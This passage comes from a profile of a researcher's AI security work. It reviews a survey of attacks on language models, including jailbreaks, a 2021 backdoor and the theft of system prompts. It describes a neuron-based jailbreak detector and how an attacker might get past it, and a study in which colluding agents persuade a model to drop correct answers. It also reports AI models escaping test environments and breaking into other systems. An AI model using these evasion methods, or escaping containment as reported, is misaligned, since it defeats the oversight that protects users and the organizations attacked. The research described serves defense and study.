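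| Privacy of data | Finding out whether a record was in the training data; extracting training text; reconstructing text from a model's numerical output; jailbreaks that reveal personal details |
| Privacy of the model | Copying a model by questioning it; stealing the hidden instructions a company gives it |

Some of these are less familiar than jailbreaks. In one experiment the authors describe, inputs designed to waste computing power increased the response time of Microsoft's online translation service from one millisecond to six seconds. An attacker who finds out that someone's record was used to train a model for diagnosing a disease has probably also learned that the person has the disease.

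The survey's map is better at classifying harms than attacks. It places jailbreaks under data privacy, but elsewhere the survey treats them as a kind of adversarial example, and the same prompt might extract either an email address or instructions for a bomb.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that larger models have become much more robust, which makes the older attacks harder and has led attackers to target safety. Ji helped develop several of those older attacks, including TextBugger and a 2021 backdoor for models that others later adapt to their own tasks. The backdoor ties the trigger to a fixed internal output instead of a particular wrong answer, so the attacker doesn't need to know the later task. The argument about robustness is plausible for attacks on classifiers, but the survey also contains evidence that chatbots remained easy to attack. Some jailbreak prompts it covers worked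 on ChatGPT and GPT-4 up to 99% of the time.

The authors treat obeying the law as part of safety, and their examples of this are political. They warn of models that glorify or vilify historical figures to turn people against the state. They cite China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that subverts state power. The map has no entry for an AI system escaping human control, a central subject of English-language writing on AI safety. The survey is mainly about attacks and harmful output, so the omission does not show what the authors think of that risk.

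### Defenses and the authors' outlook

The authors list at least one drawback for every type of defense they compare. Adversarial training makes training less efficient. Certification, which proves mathematically that small changes to an input cannot change the answer, takes a lot of computation and works only in limited cases.

A backdoor defense called ONION deletes each word of a text in turn and uses GPT-2 to check whether the text reads more naturally without it. If so, the word may be a trigger. This can catch a stray "cf" in the middle of a sentence. It is less likely to help against backdoors in the survey that are triggered by a rare sentence structure or a style such as Shakespearean English, because no single word is out of place.

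Jiang and colleagues think that training on human feedback helps limit harmful content, but that attackers can generally get around it with well-designed prompts. They write that developers would ideally remove the harmful knowledge from the model altogether, but their review suggests that this is a long way off. Many methods for making a model "unlearn" something either leave much of it in place or damage the model's other abilities. Switching off the neurons that store one person's data can also expose someone else's. The authors expect developers to reduce false statements that sound plausible, but not to eliminate them with current methods.

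The survey is a literature review, so most of the success rates in it come from the researchers who invented each method, including a "forgetting rate" of about 90% for a privacy tool. Given Carlini's findings on DEEPSEC, such figures need independent tests before anyone relies on them.

The closing outlook is mostly a forecast, in which the authors expect attacks that combine text with images and sound, attackers who steer a chatbot gradually through conversation, and attacks by groups of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. They advise companies that deploy models to check images against the accompanying text and to monitor inputs and outputs in real time. They advise researchers to develop unlearning methods with certifiable results, and ways of explaining to users how a model deletes their data. The outlook does not call for new laws or for limits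 on what developers may build.

Two papers from Ji's lab at ICLR 2026 deal with images and with groups of agents.

### Detecting jailbreaks inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so attackers can add calculated noise to an image, write a forbidden request inside it, or combine a request with a picture of something harmful. *From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak inside the model. Ji is the last author and one of two corresponding authors.

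The model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which outputs thousands of numbers. The researchers call these numbers neurons. They began by training a simple classifier on all the neurons of a single layer. It was almost perfect on the kinds of data it had trained on. On unfamiliar data, however, its worst result was below 80% accuracy, whichever layer they used. They suspected that most neurons only add noise and that one layer contains too little information, so they developed a more selective method:

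1. They take a jailbreak that worked, meaning that the model starts to comply ("Sure, here is...").
2. In one layer, they turn down each neuron by an adjustable amount between 0 and 1. An algorithm searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the model start with "Sorry" instead.
3. They keep the neurons that the algorithm turned down the most, and call them JailNeurons.
4. They do this for every third or fifth layer, depending on the model.
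5. They train a linear classifier to tell jailbreaks from harmless inputs by the values of these neurons alone.

In step 2, the algorithm minimizes *L* + 0.1 × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + ...). Each *m* is how much the algorithm turns down one neuron, and *L* gets smaller as "Sorry" becomes more likely. The second term penalizes every change, so most neurons stay as they are. Fewer than 2% of the neurons turned out to be JailNeurons.

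Gan and colleagues tested the method on four open models with about 7 billion parameters each: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. They used three sets of attacks. FigStep writes the request inside an image, JAMLLM adds noise to an image, and JailBreakV is a mixed collection. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each of several detectors caught on LLaVA, with false alarms on at most 5% of harmless inputs.

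| Detector | JailBreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailNeurons, trained on JailBreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| JailNeurons, trained on FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| JailDAM | 91.3% | 92.6% | 34.2% |
| GradSafe | 86.2% | 74.2% | 53.4% |
| CIDER | 42.6% | 1.0% | 76.6% |

JailBreakV already includes attacks of the FigStep type, so JAMLLM is the most informative test of the first detector. The detector caught 94.2% of JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA and 85.3% on Janus-Pro, more than any of its seven rivals. The version trained only on FigStep did much worse, and four of the rivals beat it on JAMLLM attacks against LLaVA. The authors conclude that their method significantly outperforms all the others, but their figures support this only when the training attacks are varied.

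The choice of harmless examples matters just as much. When these examples were varied questions about images, the detector raised false alarms on at most 2.2% of the inputs in five harmless datasets. When they were multiple-choice questions, the rate reached 34.6% on ordinary text prompts. The authors suspect that this second detector had learned to recognize the format of the questions instead of harmful intent.

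The detector is fast because it runs the model only once and can block a request before the model writes anything. On LLaVA, it took about one second to process a FigStep attack, compared with 12 seconds for the model to answer. It saves time only on requests it blocks.

To test whether the JailNeurons matter, the researchers switched them off during 500 successful attacks, one layer at a time. The probability of "Sorry" rose from almost zero to about 20% on Janus-Pro and 26% to 46% on LLaVA. Switching off five times as many random neurons had almost no effect. The test is partly circular because the researchers had selected these neurons for this effect. It still shows that a small group of neurons can influence whether a jailbreak works, although switching off one layer's group usually isn't enough to stop it.

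The method requires access to a model's internals, so a company could use it to protect its own model but an outsider could not. The detector also makes mistakes on borderline requests, such as a question about the main events of World War II, and raises more false alarms on tests of harmless questions that look dangerous. In the main experiments, the attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who did could search for an image that jailbreaks the model while keeping the JailNeurons at normal values. Carlini raised a similar objection to DEEPSEC, and it applies here until someone tries such an attack.

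Ji and Yuyou Gan, the paper's first author, had also worked on *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier visual system for understanding jailbreaks rather than blocking them, which is the detector's purpose. It lets experts follow harmful meaning from layer to layer and see which neurons act together.

### When a group talks an agent out of the right answer

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026), which lists Ji as the last of ten authors, tests whether AI agents that talk to each other develop shared false memories similar to those people have. In people, this is called the Mandela effect, because many wrongly remember that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. He died in 2013.

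They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then joined a conversation in which the other agents all argued for the same wrong answer. In one version, these agents took turns supporting it. In the other, they had roles: one proposed the wrong answer, one invented details, one agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in.

The researchers then asked the question again, either in the same conversation or in a new one. In the new conversation, the model saw only a short summary of what the group had concluded, which served as its long-term memory. The main measure is the share of a model's originally correct answers that became wrong. These are the results for six of the models:

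| Model | Wrong when alone | Correct answers lost, group without roles | Correct answers lost, group with roles | Correct answers lost, summary of group without roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 31.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 35.2% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 67.0% | 68.7% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.2% | 60.6% | 47.8% | 43.4% |
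| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.6% | 61.7% | 99.5% | 85.1% |

Every model gave up many correct answers under direct pressure, even on general knowledge, where the models rarely made mistakes when answering alone. Larger size did not reliably help, and the largest Qwen3 model was slightly more vulnerable than the smallest. GPT-5 recovered almost completely when it saw only the summary, but Llama 3.1-8B did worse.

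Xu and colleagues found that groups with roles are more persuasive, and they name DeepSeek as the only exception. But in their results, Llama 3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3 also lost more correct answers to the group without roles.

The figures for summaries of the group with roles have a more serious problem. According to one table, GPT-5 lost only 1.67% of its correct answers in that test. It got 17.63% of the questions wrong when answering alone, so its error rate afterward could be at most about 19%, but another table puts it at 39.33%. The two tables contradict each other in this way for ten of the 13 models. The paper cites the 1.67% as evidence that GPT-5 resists lasting false memories. The result without roles is better to cite because it supports the same conclusion and has no such contradiction.

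The group with roles was most persuasive with six agents, and with nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they did alone. The researchers guess from the error rates that a large, well-coordinated group makes a model suspicious. This led them to a defense that tells the model to look for signs of manipulation in the conversation, which reduced GPT-4o's losses to the group with roles from 56% to 25.2%. Telling it to settle on its own answer first, and to change it only for good reasons, reduced them to 17%.

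They also trained Llama 3.1-8B to resist. Training only on examples of resistance cut its losses to a misleading group from 99.5% to 18.2%, but the model then rejected good advice too. When the group argued for the right answer, it still abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers. Adding examples of useful cooperation cut this to 1.1%, while losses to a misleading group rose only slightly, to 21.5%. This is probably the paper's most useful result, because an agent working in a team also needs to accept good advice.

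The experiment tests one model against others that follow instructions to mislead it, although the title suggests a group that drifts into error together. It therefore provides little evidence of how often honest agents would reach a false consensus by themselves. The authors acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are simpler than real teamwork, where discussions are open-ended and roles change. They released their code and data but warned that others could use the persuasive false stories to manipulate models.

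### How much of the recent work is about language models

Another of the lab's ICLR 2026 papers is about automated jailbreak testing. In May, ML Anthology listed five papers by Ji from 2026. Three are about language models, including models that also process images, and the other two are about finding anomalies in time-series data and about backdoors in systems that learn to make decisions. Only one of the six papers listed for 2025 was about language models, and it covered how to recognize code they had written.

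All five papers from 2026 come from one conference and are only a small part of the lab's output for the year. The share for the whole lab could be quite different, so the shift may not be as rapid as it looks.

### Public statements on AI risk and governance

The closest thing to a policy statement with Ji's name on it is *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity*, a June 2026 article in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* about how AI is changing the protection of computer networks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that stealthier and faster-changing attacks, together with the state's urgent demand for security, are altering how government, research institutes and companies work together. They discuss critical infrastructure, national data security and China's sovereignty in cyberspace, and propose a framework for governance. Ji is the fourth of seven authors, and the corresponding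 author is Feng Dengguo of the academy's Institute of Software, so the article is weak evidence of Ji's personal views.

Ji does not seem to have given his own opinion on the risks of AI, or on how governments should regulate it, in any talk, interview or signed statement in Chinese or English. His views cannot be inferred from his research on jailbreaks, because someone who studies them could hold almost any view on these questions.

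In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. They asked developers to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet at first, and called for an international body to set standards and record such failures. Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University signed the letter, but it is unconfirmed whether Ji did.
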